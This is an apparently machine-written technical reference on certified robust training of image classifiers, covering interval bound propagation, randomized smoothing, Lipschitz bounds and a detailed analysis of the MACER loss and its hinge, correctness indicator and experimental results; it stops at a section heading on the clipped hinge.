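# Design choices in certified robust losses: hinge margins, skipping misclassified inputs, and ramping the perturbation radius during training

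## What a certified robust loss measures

A deliberately chosen change to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network classify it differently. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The usual remedy, adversarial training, searches for such images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This makes the network harder to fool, but failing to find an adversarial example is weak evidence that none exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight on which 200 steps of a standard gradient attack, restarted ten times, produced no error. An exhaustive search over the same range of changes found a version that the network classified as a two.

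Adversarial training searches for allowed changes to an input that cause errors, while certified training calculates a proven bound on the network's output over all allowed changes. That bound enters the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The resulting networks are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones, and the size of the drop depends partly on the shape of the loss. Three choices matter here: whether an input stops contributing once it is certified by some margin, whether the robust term leaves out inputs that the network misclassifies, and whether the allowed change grows from zero during training.

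### Radius, margin and accuracy

The perturbation radius (ε) is the size of the input change that a prediction must withstand, and the norm determines how that size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each coordinate separately, so ε = 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to eight steps on a scale of 255. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ℓ2 radius of 1 can alter one pixel by 255 steps or a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The training radius, which is used in the loss, can differ from the test radius, which is used to evaluate the finished network. Gowal and colleagues found that a larger training radius helped their networks generalise.

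A classifier computes one score per class, also called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Its margin on an input is the true class's score minus the best other score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. For robustness the relevant number is the smallest margin anywhere within the radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write it as a double minimum, over all inputs x′ within ε of x and over all wrong classes i:

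min over x′, min over i ≠ y, of f(x′)[y] − f(x′)[i]

Here y is the true class and f(x′)[i] is the score of class i. A certified margin is a proved lower bound on this minimum. If it is positive, no allowed change to the input can alter the prediction. If it is negative, either the network misclassifies some input within the radius or the bound is too loose to tell.

One can also fix the input and vary the radius. The true robust radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. The certified radius is the largest radius at which a given method proves that the correct prediction does not change, so it never exceeds the true radius. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) sets both radii to zero for a misclassified input. Otherwise, a network could be credited with large radii on inputs it gets wrong, because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that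 it is correct, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the test radius. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under known attacks (*LiST*, 2026). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists six networks from recent certified training. One, a seven-layer convolutional network, reaches 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The same architecture trained for 8/255 reaches 57.19% clean and 35.49% certified accuracy.

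### Why the loss uses a bound

An exact (or "complete") verifier can decide whether the smallest margin is positive given enough time, but it may need too much. Most of the networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, a), which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls a unit unstable when its input can take either sign within the radius. A complete verifier may have to treat both cases for every unstable unit, and the number of combinations doubles with each one. *Reluplex* (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

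Froese, Grillo and colleagues later proved, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), that it is NP-hard even to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a result of Soltanalian showing that, under a standard complexity assumption, the hard cases are not just rare settings of the weights that a little random noise would remove.

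Worst-case theorems can overstate the difficulty of exact verification in practice, so measured running times matter more. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 exact checks on the six networks, 10,000 for each, using α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 checks ended undecided, and those alone took about 35 days of computing. On one wide CIFAR-10 network, 14.33% of checks were undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.28% and 74.61%. Training had already made these networks easier to verify. A training run would need to repeat such checks many times for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, because every weight update invalidates the earlier results.

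Researchers therefore train on a bound that is quick to compute and use exact verification, if at all, only on the finished network. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes on each test image, used a simpler relaxation if the solver timed out, and counted the image as a failure if the relaxation was also inconclusive. Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier as well as the network.

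Adversarial training computes its loss at the worst input it finds, so the value is at or below the true worst case. Certified training computes its loss from the certified margin, which Kaulen and colleagues note gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A high certified loss can come from a fragile network, a loose bound, or both, and training can lower it by fixing either. Much of the success of certified training comes from reducing the slack in the bound, as the weights settle where a crude bound is accurate.

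### Interval bound propagation

The crudest bound in common use is also the most successful in training. Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses the allowed inputs in a box and pushes the box through the network layer by layer, so that every neuron gets a lower and an upper limit. It is convenient to describe the box by its centre μ and its half-width r. At the input, the centre is x and the half-width is ε in every coordinate. A layer with weight matrix W and bias b then gives

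μ_k = W μ_{k−1} + b  and  r_k = |W| r_{k−1},

where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The centre moves just as an ordinary input would. The half-widths can only add up, since the bound has to let each coordinate push in its worst direction. For ReLU, or any other increasing activation, one applies the function to the two endpoints μ − r and μ + r. Gowal and colleagues put the total cost at about two forward passes through the network.

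For example, a network with inputs x1 and x2 might have hidden units h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), with margin h1 − 0.25·h2. At the input (0.6, 0.2), h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 0.8, so the clean margin is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

Now let each input coordinate move by up to ε. Both rows of |W| are (1, 1), so both hidden units get the half-width 2ε. As long as ε stays below 0.2, both intervals remain positive and ReLU leaves them as they are: h1 lies between 0.4 − 2ε and 0.4 + 2ε, and h2 between 0.8 − 2ε and 0.8 + 2ε. The lowest margin that these intervals permit combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2:

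(0.4 − 2ε) − 0.25·(0.8 + 2ε) = 0.2 − 2.5ε

This certified margin reaches zero at ε = 0.08, which is the certified radius.

The true radius is larger than the one IBP certifies. While both units are active, the margin equals 0.75·x1 − 1.25·x2, and the worst allowed change lowers x1 and raises x2. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.2 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.1. IBP gives a looser bound because it combines the smallest h1, which requires a lower x1, with the largest h2, which requires a higher x1. No single input does both, but the box does not encode that the two units share an input. At a test radius of 0.09, the true worst-case margin is 0.02 and IBP returns −0.025, so an exact verifier would count this input toward certified accuracy and IBP would not.

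The certified radius in this example also depends on how the last layer is bounded. Suppose the true class has the score h1 + 0.25·h2 and the other class has the score 0.5·h2, so their difference is the same margin as before. Bounding the two scores separately gives at least 0.6 − 2.5ε for the true class and at most 0.4 + ε for the other, so the certified margin is 0.2 − 3.5ε and the radius is 0.057. If the two rows of last-layer weights are subtracted before bounding, h2 appears once instead of twice and the radius is 0.08 again. Gowal and colleagues fold the last linear layer into the margin in this way, which tightens the bound and adds almost no computation.

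On an ordinary network, IBP is usually far too loose to prove anything useful. Gowal and colleagues found in 2018 that training a network on the IBP bound makes the bound tight for that network, and that this approach beat methods with more refined relaxations. Kaulen and colleagues still found in 2026 that IBP-based methods give the best results in this line of work, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* places IBP at the core of all recent leading methods.

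### Randomized smoothing

A different certificate leaves the network's inner workings alone. In randomized smoothing one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the majority vote. The certificate belongs to the voting classifier and not to the network underneath. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy lands in the winning class. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p_A exceeds one half, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

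R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a winning probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a probability of 0.99 gives 1.16. For two classes the proof goes through the least favourable classifier with the same p_A, which turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Shifting the noise by a distance d towards that boundary lowers the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and this stays above one half exactly while d is below R. Nobody can certify more from p_A alone, since some classifier with that p_A fails just beyond R.

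Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network either. Cohen and colleagues guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then draw 100,000 more and compute a lower confidence limit on p_A. If the limit is above one half, they put it into the formula; otherwise the procedure abstains. The radius is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the confidence limit stays below 1, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ, as Sun, Mao and colleagues note in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025). The method scales to large networks, but certifying the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

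### Lipschitz bounds

The certificate that takes the least compute uses a Lipschitz bound and needs only one forward pass and a division. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the scores have a known constant L in the ℓ2 norm, an input change of length ε moves the margin by at most √2·L·ε, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) introduced this form for training. In the ℓ∞ norm with L = 1, an input change of size ε can lower the true class's score by up to ε and raise a rival's by up to ε, so a correct prediction is safe whenever half the margin exceeds ε. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this test.

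Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a constant for the whole network. In the small example, the hidden layer can double an ℓ∞ change, ReLU does not increase it, and the final combination can multiply it by 1.25. The product, 2.5, bounds the change in the margin directly, so no further factor of 2 is needed, and the margin of 0.2 gives a certified radius of 0.2/2.5 = 0.08. IBP gave the same radius here, but in general its bounds can depend on the input's position, whereas a global constant has to hold everywhere.

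In deep networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often too loose a bound to be useful. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that for an ordinary trained network it was about 40 times the true global constant, which shrinks every certified radius by the same factor. Lipschitz networks avoid this by giving each layer a constant of 1. They long had a reputation for failing on large datasets, but *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them to billions of parameters and improved on earlier certified accuracy on ImageNet.

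The Lipschitz view also shows why the margin alone is a poor measure of robustness. Doubling the last-layer weights in the example doubles the clean margin to 0.4 and changes the certified margin to 0.4 − 5ε, but the certified radius is still 0.08. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that any network's scores can be rescaled without changing its predictions or robustness. If the network's Lipschitz constant is fixed, the margin corresponds to a distance, so a threshold on the margin sets a required distance. In an unconstrained network, only the sign of the certified margin has a fixed meaning, because larger weights can raise a positive margin above any threshold.

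### From margin to loss

A certified robust loss turns a certified margin m into a quantity that training can minimise. For two classes, the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)). The hinge loss is max(0, τ − m), where τ is a threshold. The derivative of the loss with respect to m shows how strongly training tries to increase the margin on an input. With τ = 1, the two losses compare as follows.

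| Certified margin m | Cross-entropy | Its slope | Hinge | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | −0.881 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.500 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | −0.378 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | −0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Only the hinge loss gives an input zero gradient once its margin is large enough. Under cross-entropy, an input with a margin of 5 still has a small gradient, and 75 such inputs have the same total slope as one input with a margin of 0. Whether these small gradients are useful or wasteful is an open question. Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage in some circumstances that cross-entropy enlarges the margin without a threshold. In ordinary, uncertified classification, *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss* (2020) proposed a modified hinge that supplies gradients where the plain one has none, and reported higher test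 accuracy than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The contrast between the two losses also depends partly on scale. Multiplying the margin by 10 inside the cross-entropy reduces the slope at m = 2 to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is effectively zero. Multiplying it by a very small number instead makes the loss almost a straight line, so the slope is about the same for every input, whatever its margin. A hinge is also a straight line over the inputs if its threshold lies above every margin. Béthune and colleagues showed that, in 1-Lipschitz networks, changing either this scale factor or the hinge's threshold trades accuracy against robustness. A comparison of the two losses at a single setting of each may therefore reflect the settings more than the shapes of the losses.

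At the other end of the table, the plain hinge keeps a slope of −1 however badly the network misclassifies an input, and the slope of cross-entropy approaches −1. A designer who wants to leave such inputs out has to do so explicitly, either by multiplying the robust term by zero when the clean prediction is wrong or by flattening the hinge there, which gives the clipped hinge. An input can be classified correctly and still have a negative certified margin, like the one in the example at ε = 0.09. Zhai and colleagues base their loss on separating this kind of certified error from errors in the clean prediction.

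The radius ε used in the loss can also change during training. At ε = 0 the box is a single point, so the certified margin equals the clean margin and a robust term built on cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss. Raising ε changes which inputs contribute to the gradient. With a hinge threshold of 0.1, the example input contributes nothing until ε passes 0.04. Beyond that, the hinge applies its full slope to the input's margin, although the prediction remains provably safe up to 0.08.

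Designing a certified loss involves three choices. The first is whether an input still contributes to the loss after its robustness has been proved with some margin. The second is whether the robust term applies to misclassified inputs or leaves them to the ordinary classification loss. The third is whether training uses the full radius from the first step or increases the radius gradually, and if so, how fast.

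## A hinge on the certified radius for correct inputs only: MACER

Before MACER, two methods had applied a hinge to a distance in input space. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions of that space, and Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, measure two distances from each training input: d_B to the edge of its region, and d_D to the decision boundary of the linear function that holds there. They give d_D a minus sign if the network misclassifies the input. For a correct input, no change shorter than both distances can alter the prediction. Their regularizer, added to the ordinary cross-entropy, penalises each distance when it is short:

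max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

In their searches, the best thresholds γ_B and γ_D were equal, and usually 1.5 to 2 times the test radius. A misclassified input has a negative d_D, so its second penalty exceeds 1 and keeps its full slope no matter how wrong the prediction is. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) replaces the linear regions with linear bounds on the scores that hold for every allowed perturbation. Each wrong class then gives a plane in input space where the bound on the margin is zero. The penalty sums max(0, 1 − d/α) over the four nearest planes, where d is the signed distance to the plane and α is 1.5 times the target radius. The distance d is negative if the network misclassifies the input or if the bound is too loose to certify it, and such inputs again keep the full slope. Liu and colleagues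 leave the penalty off early in training, when the bounds give little information.

Liu and colleagues also tried the hinge on scores instead of distances. They replaced the cross-entropy on bounded scores in Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's 2018 method with a hinge, but the results did not improve. They attribute this to the size of the scores, which differs from input to input, so no single threshold suits them all, whereas a distance means the same thing for every input. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, their own method had a clean error of 28.9%, against 39.3% for Wong and Kolter's, at nearly the same certified error (48.4% against 48.0%). However, that version also trains on adversarial examples. Without them, its clean error was 39.2% and its certified error 52.7%, so the hinge alone does not explain the gain.

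MACER, short for "maximizing the certified radius", applies the hinge to the certified radius from randomized smoothing. Unlike the two earlier methods, it has no robust term for misclassified inputs.

### Splitting the certified error

Zhai and colleagues start from the error they want to reduce. At a test radius ε, an input counts as an error if its certified radius CR is below ε. This happens in exactly two ways: the smoothed classifier is wrong, or it is right but not robust enough. Writing 1[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise,

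1[CR < ε] = 1[wrong] + 1[right and CR < ε]

Gradient descent cannot work on these zero-one quantities, so each needs a stand-in. Zhai and colleagues set three conditions for the stand-ins:

- C1: each one is an upper bound on the error it replaces, so that a low loss implies a low certified error.
- C2: each one has a usable gradient with respect to the network's weights.
- C3: the values and gradients are numerically stable.

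For the classification error they choose cross-entropy. (With natural logarithms this is an upper bound only up to a constant factor, because the cross-entropy of an input tied between two classes is 0.69 and not 1.) For the robustness error they choose a hinge on the radius, multiplied by an indicator of correctness:

λ · max(ε + ε̃ − CR, 0) · 1[right]

Here ε̃ is an extra distance beyond the test radius and λ is a weight of at least 1/ε̃. If the prediction is correct and CR is below ε, the bracket is larger than ε̃, so the term is larger than 1 and C1 holds.

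The split explains why the indicator is there, but C1 does not require it, because dropping the indicator can only make the term larger, and a larger term is still an upper bound. The effect of dropping it depends on how the radius of a misclassified input is defined. The radius is usually defined as zero, so the hinge would take its maximum value for every such input and still supply no gradient. Only a signed distance, like those of Croce and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, would make the robust term push misclassified inputs towards the correct side. Without one, only cross-entropy supplies a gradient for these inputs, whether or not the indicator is kept.

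### From votes to averaged probabilities

The hinge needs a certified radius with a gradient. MACER uses a form of the smoothing certificate that includes the runner-up class:

CR = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is the probability that the classifier assigns a noisy copy of the input to the true class, and p₂ is the highest such probability among the other classes. With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

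During training, one has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from a few noisy copies. With 16 copies, for example, a class's share of the votes is always a multiple of 1/16. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips a vote, so the gradient of the vote share is zero nearly everywhere and C2 fails.

Zhai and colleagues therefore average probabilities instead of counting votes. The softmax function turns the scores u of a noisy copy into probabilities proportional to exp(βu), where the constant β controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The average of these probabilities over the copies changes smoothly with the weights. As β grows, each copy's output approaches an all-or-nothing vote and the average approaches the vote share. The main experiments use β = 16.

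This "soft" classifier has its own certificate. If a function takes values between 0 and 1, then Φ⁻¹ of its average over Gaussian noise is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. As with Lipschitz networks, the true class therefore stays ahead under an input change of length d as long as d/σ is less than half the gap, which gives the same formula for CR as before. Apart from sampling error, MACER thus trains on a valid certified radius. For the final test, Zhai and colleagues compute the radius from votes instead, which gave larger certified radii in their comparisons.

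Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, object that averaging rules out many good solutions. Under voting, a network does not have to be confident. If there are two classes and every noisy copy gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the true class wins every vote, and the certified radius is as large as the test allows. But the soft average is only 0.6, which gives a radius of 0.25σ, so MACER would keep pushing the scores apart. Jeong and Shin found that the gaps between scores spread over much larger values in a MACER network than in one trained with their own method.

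### The loss and one training step

Let ξ be the gap Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂), estimated from the averaged probabilities, so that CR = σξ/2. The full MACER loss for one input is

−log p_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0) · 1[right], with γ = 2(ε + ε̃)/σ

where p_y is the averaged probability of the true class. In practice one sets γ directly and never chooses ε and ε̃ separately. One step of training goes as follows:

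1. Draw a batch of n training inputs and make k noisy copies of each.
2. Run the network on all copies and average the softmax probabilities for each input.
3. Select the inputs whose true class has the highest average.
4. For each selected input, find the runner-up class and compute ξ.
5. Add the cross-entropy of all n inputs to the hinge terms of the selected ones, divide by n, and update the weights.

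MACER's settings for the smallest noise level on CIFAR-10 are σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and γ = 8. With these settings, an input with averaged probabilities of 0.90 for the true class and 0.05 for the runner-up has ξ = 1.28 + 1.64 = 2.93 and a radius of 0.37. Its robust term is 1.5 × (8 − 2.93) = 7.6, while its cross-entropy is 0.1. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the robust term, even though the input is classified correctly with fairly high confidence.

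Because the last step divides by n, the robust term gains weight as accuracy rises, without any schedule. An untrained network classifies about a tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly, so about a tenth of the batch contributes a robust term at first, and more inputs contribute as the network improves. The noise level σ and the threshold γ stay fixed, so this is not a ramp of the radius. This automatic increase was not enough for the CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1.00, which Zhai and colleagues trained with λ = 0 until the learning rate had dropped, and then with λ = 12.

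### The stability argument

Zhai and colleagues justify the hinge mainly by C3. They write that directly maximising the radius leads to exploding gradients, because the derivative of Φ⁻¹ is huge near 0 and near 1. The table shows how fast the derivative grows. Its figures and the other worked numbers below are this reference's own calculations. The last column gives the change in Φ⁻¹(p) per unit of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For two classes, the log-odds equal β times the difference between their scores.

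| Probability p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Change per unit of p | Change per unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 38 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 | 0.30 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 2,500 | 0.25 |
| 0.999999 | 4.75 | 202,000 | 0.20 |

Both rates are the same at p and at 1 − p, so a true-class probability of 0.000001 also has a derivative of 202,000. A loss that rewarded the radius without limit would therefore have very large derivatives near both 0 and 1. The hinge avoids those near 1, because an input has no robust gradient once ξ reaches γ. It doesn't avoid those near 0, where the network is confidently wrong, ξ is negative and the hinge is fully active. Leaving out misclassified inputs avoids these.

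Zhai and colleagues prove that the derivatives are bounded when the loss uses only correctly classified inputs and applies the hinge. With K classes, the true class of a selected input has the highest average probability, so p₁ is at least 1/K. The hinge keeps p₁ below some value p* < 1. The other classes share the remaining probability, which is at least 1 − p*, so the runner-up has at least (1 − p*)/(K − 1) and stays away from 0.

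The bound is loose in practice. With γ = 8 and ten classes, the derivative can reach about 7,500 for p₁ and 22,000 for p₂. These large derivatives are harmless because training adjusts scores rather than probabilities, and a probability near 0 or 1 hardly responds to changes in the scores. This more than offsets their size, so the change per unit of log-odds falls from 0.63 to 0.20 as p approaches 1 (last column). Disagreement among the noisy copies weakens the response further.

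In exact arithmetic the explosion never reaches the weights, but rounding can still cause problems. Single-precision arithmetic stores a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 as exactly 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. Multiplying an infinite derivative by a zero one gives an undefined result, which can ruin the whole update. Leaving out inputs at both extremes is a sensible way to prevent this, but rounding is a weaker reason for the two cuts than the one Zhai and colleagues give. Other protections, such as limiting the probabilities to a safe range, would allow a gradient for most misclassified inputs.

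### Where the hinge ends and where it begins

With γ = 8, the hinge reaches zero at a radius of σγ/2 = 4σ, which is beyond the maximum of about 3.8σ that the standard test can certify. For two classes, a correctly classified input drops out of the robust term only when its true-class probability, averaged over 16 noisy copies, exceeds Φ(4) = 0.99997. Even if 15 of the copies had a probability of 1, the last would still need 0.9995.

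Few inputs are likely to meet this requirement. At σ = 0.25 the cut-off is a radius of 1.0, and the trained MACER network certifies only 43% of the test images at a radius of 0.75. Training images probably do somewhat better, but most of them should still contribute to the last pass through the training set. For most inputs, MACER's hinge therefore behaves like a loss that falls at a constant rate as the radius grows. The earlier regularizers differed because their thresholds, at 1.5 to 2 times the radius of interest, were easy to reach.

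At the other end of the hinge, the loss jumps up when an input becomes correct. Suppose the true class is just behind the leading class. The indicator is 0, and so is the robust term. If a small update then puts the true class just ahead, ξ is close to 0 and the robust term is about (λσ/2) · γ = 1.5 × 8 = 12. An input tied between two classes has a cross-entropy of about 0.7, so if it falls on the wrong side of the tie, its loss is lower than that of every correct input with a radius below 0.94.

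The jump in the loss does not affect gradient descent, because the indicator is constant on either side of the tie and its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Cross-entropy keeps pushing a misclassified input towards the correct class, and once the input is correctly classified, the hinge pushes it further in the same direction. Giving every misclassified input a constant robust term of 12 instead of 0 would remove the jump and leave all gradients unchanged. A later method for ℓ∞-distance networks uses a continuous loss of this kind, the clipped hinge.

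The gradient changes abruptly at the tie. If all noisy copies have the same pair of scores and only the robust term uses β = 16, cross-entropy pushes the scores apart with a slope of 0.5, and the robust term adds a slope of about 30 as soon as the input is classified correctly. With these settings, the indicator therefore gives correctly classified inputs many times more influence on the weights than misclassified ones.

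### Results

Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with two other ways of training a smoothed classifier. Gaussian training, from Cohen and colleagues, applies cross-entropy to noisy images. SmoothAdv, introduced by Hadi Salman and colleagues in 2019, adversarially trains the smoothed classifier with perturbations chosen to mislead the average over noisy copies. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four ℓ2 radii and the average certified radius (ACR) over the test images, with misclassified images counted as zero.

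| σ | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 75% | 43% | 26% | 0 | 0.416 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74% | 57% | 47% | 0 | 0.538 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 81% | 59% | 43% | 0 | 0.556 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 65% | 41% | 32% | 9% | 0.491 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 50% | 44% | 40% | 29% | 0.709 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 66% | 53% | 46% | 19% | 0.726 |
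| 1.00 | Gaussian | 47% | 34% | 28% | 14% | 0.458 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 45% | 38% | 35% | 25% | 0.787 |
| 1.00 | MACER | 45% | 38% | 35% | 25% | 0.792 |

MACER does much better than Gaussian training, and at the two lower noise levels it loses no accuracy at radius 0. Its ACR is only slightly higher than SmoothAdv's, and its accuracy is distributed differently across radii. At σ = 0.50, MACER is 16 points ahead at radius 0 and 10 points behind at radius 1.5. These are the figures as first published. Jeong and Shin later found that they came from a sample of 500 test images, and measured an ACR of 0.531 instead of 0.556 on the full test set, slightly below SmoothAdv's.

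ImageNet shows the same pattern. At σ = 0.50, MACER reached a certified accuracy of 64% at radius 0, against 57% for Gaussian training and 54% for SmoothAdv. At radius 1.5, MACER reached 31%, Gaussian training 29% and SmoothAdv 37%. The ACR was 0.831 for MACER, 0.720 for Gaussian training and 0.815 for SmoothAdv. On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Zhai and colleagues compared MACER only with Gaussian training. MACER had a higher ACR at every noise level tested, but on MNIST with σ = 1.00 its accuracy at radius 0 was 89%, against 95% for Gaussian training.

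MACER's clearer advantage over SmoothAdv was speed, because it does not search for adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, an epoch took 504 seconds instead of 1,990. Zhai and colleagues used part of the time saved to train MACER for 440 epochs, against 150 for SmoothAdv, and it still finished in 62 hours instead of 83. When they stopped MACER at 150 epochs, it took 21 hours, but its lead in ACR mostly disappeared. It scored 0.531 against SmoothAdv's 0.538 at σ = 0.25, and 0.712 against 0.709 at σ = 0.50. On ImageNet, MACER took 118 hours and SmoothAdv 193. Gaussian training was much faster than either, taking 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10 and 54 on ImageNet.

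Jeong and Shin found a smaller difference when they timed MACER against the best SmoothAdv setting for σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10. MACER took 14.1 hours and SmoothAdv took 23.1. But MACER used 9.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 3.0 for SmoothAdv, because it processes 16 copies of every image at once.

### Varying the weight and the threshold

Zhai and colleagues varied λ, γ, k and β one at a time on CIFAR-10. They report a single result per setting. Each accuracy is measured on 500 test images and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

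Varying the weight λ shows how much the robust term contributes. With λ = 0, only cross-entropy remains, computed on the average over 16 noisy copies. At σ = 0.25, this gave an ACR of 0.488, compared with 0.416 for Gaussian training, and λ = 12 raised it to 0.556. About half of MACER's gain over Gaussian training at this noise level therefore does not come from the hinge or the indicator. The robust term contributes far more at σ = 0.50, where the ACR was 0.491 for Gaussian training, 0.515 with λ = 0 and 0.726 with λ = 4.

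Raising λ further trades accuracy for robustness. At σ = 0.50, going from λ = 0 to λ = 16 lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 69% to 60% and raised it at radius 1.5 from 6% to 21%. Meeting the upper-bound condition C1 does not seem to matter much. At σ = 0.25 with γ = 8, λ = 1 is too small to satisfy C1 at any positive test radius, yet it raised the ACR from 0.488 to 0.516.

The test of γ gives direct evidence on whether certified inputs should stop contributing to the loss. It used λ = 12 at both noise levels. The cut-off radius in the table is σγ/2, and the largest radius that the test can certify at σ = 0.25 is about 0.95.

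| γ | Cut-off radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius 0 | Radius 0.75 | ACR at σ = 0.25 | ACR at σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 82% | 26% | 0.455 | 0.549 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 83% | 35% | 0.521 | 0.676 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 80% | 40% | 0.539 | 0.706 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 81% | 43% | 0.556 | 0.712 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 78% | 44% | 0.543 | 0.707 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 76% | 42% | 0.534 | 0.712 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 76% | 44% | 0.536 | 0.634 |
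| 16 | 2.00 | 75% | 44% | 0.534 | 0.695 |

Dropping inputs from the robust term at a small radius is clearly harmful if one wants large certified radii. With γ = 2 and σ = 0.25, an input stops contributing at a radius of 0.25, and the ACR of 0.455 is lower than with no robust term. The gains from a higher cut-off end roughly where it passes the largest radius that the test can certify. Beyond that point, accuracy at radius 0.75 stays level while accuracy at radius 0 drops from 81% to 75%, so pushing inputs past what the test can measure appears to do moderate harm.

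Setting γ = 16 is close to having no hinge, since for two classes an input would need a true-class probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1 to drop out. Training still succeeded, with an ACR of 0.534 instead of 0.556 at σ = 0.25 and 0.695 instead of 0.712 at σ = 0.50. This fits the calculation above, in which the steep derivatives cancel before they reach the scores. At σ = 0.50, the ACR for γ = 14 is much lower than for the settings on either side, which shows how much single runs can vary.

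The same average over noisy copies determines both the radius and whether an input counts as correct, so the number of copies affects both. With λ = 12 and σ = 0.50, one copy gave an ACR of 0.306, far below the 0.515 from 16 copies without the robust term. The ACR rose to 0.589 with two copies and 0.712 with 16. It was less sensitive to the constant β. At σ = 0.25, β values from 2 to 32 gave an ACR between 0.534 and 0.556, and values of 1 and 64 gave lower results.

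Zhai and colleagues report no experiment, even in the appendix, that keeps the hinge but removes the indicator so that misclassified inputs also contribute. The closest evidence comes from Jeong and Shin, who start from the same split of the certified error but drop the correctness condition when they bound the second part. Their robust term penalises disagreement between each noisy copy's prediction and the average prediction, whether or not the average prediction is correct. In their evaluation on the full CIFAR-10 test set, this method had a higher ACR than MACER at σ = 0.25 (0.551 against 0.531) and σ = 0.50 (0.737 against 0.691), and almost the same ACR at σ = 1.00 (0.742 against 0.744). The two methods also differ in other ways, but a smoothed classifier can evidently reach a high ACR with a robust term that covers every input.

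## When a plain hinge fails: ℓ∞-distance nets and the clipped hinge

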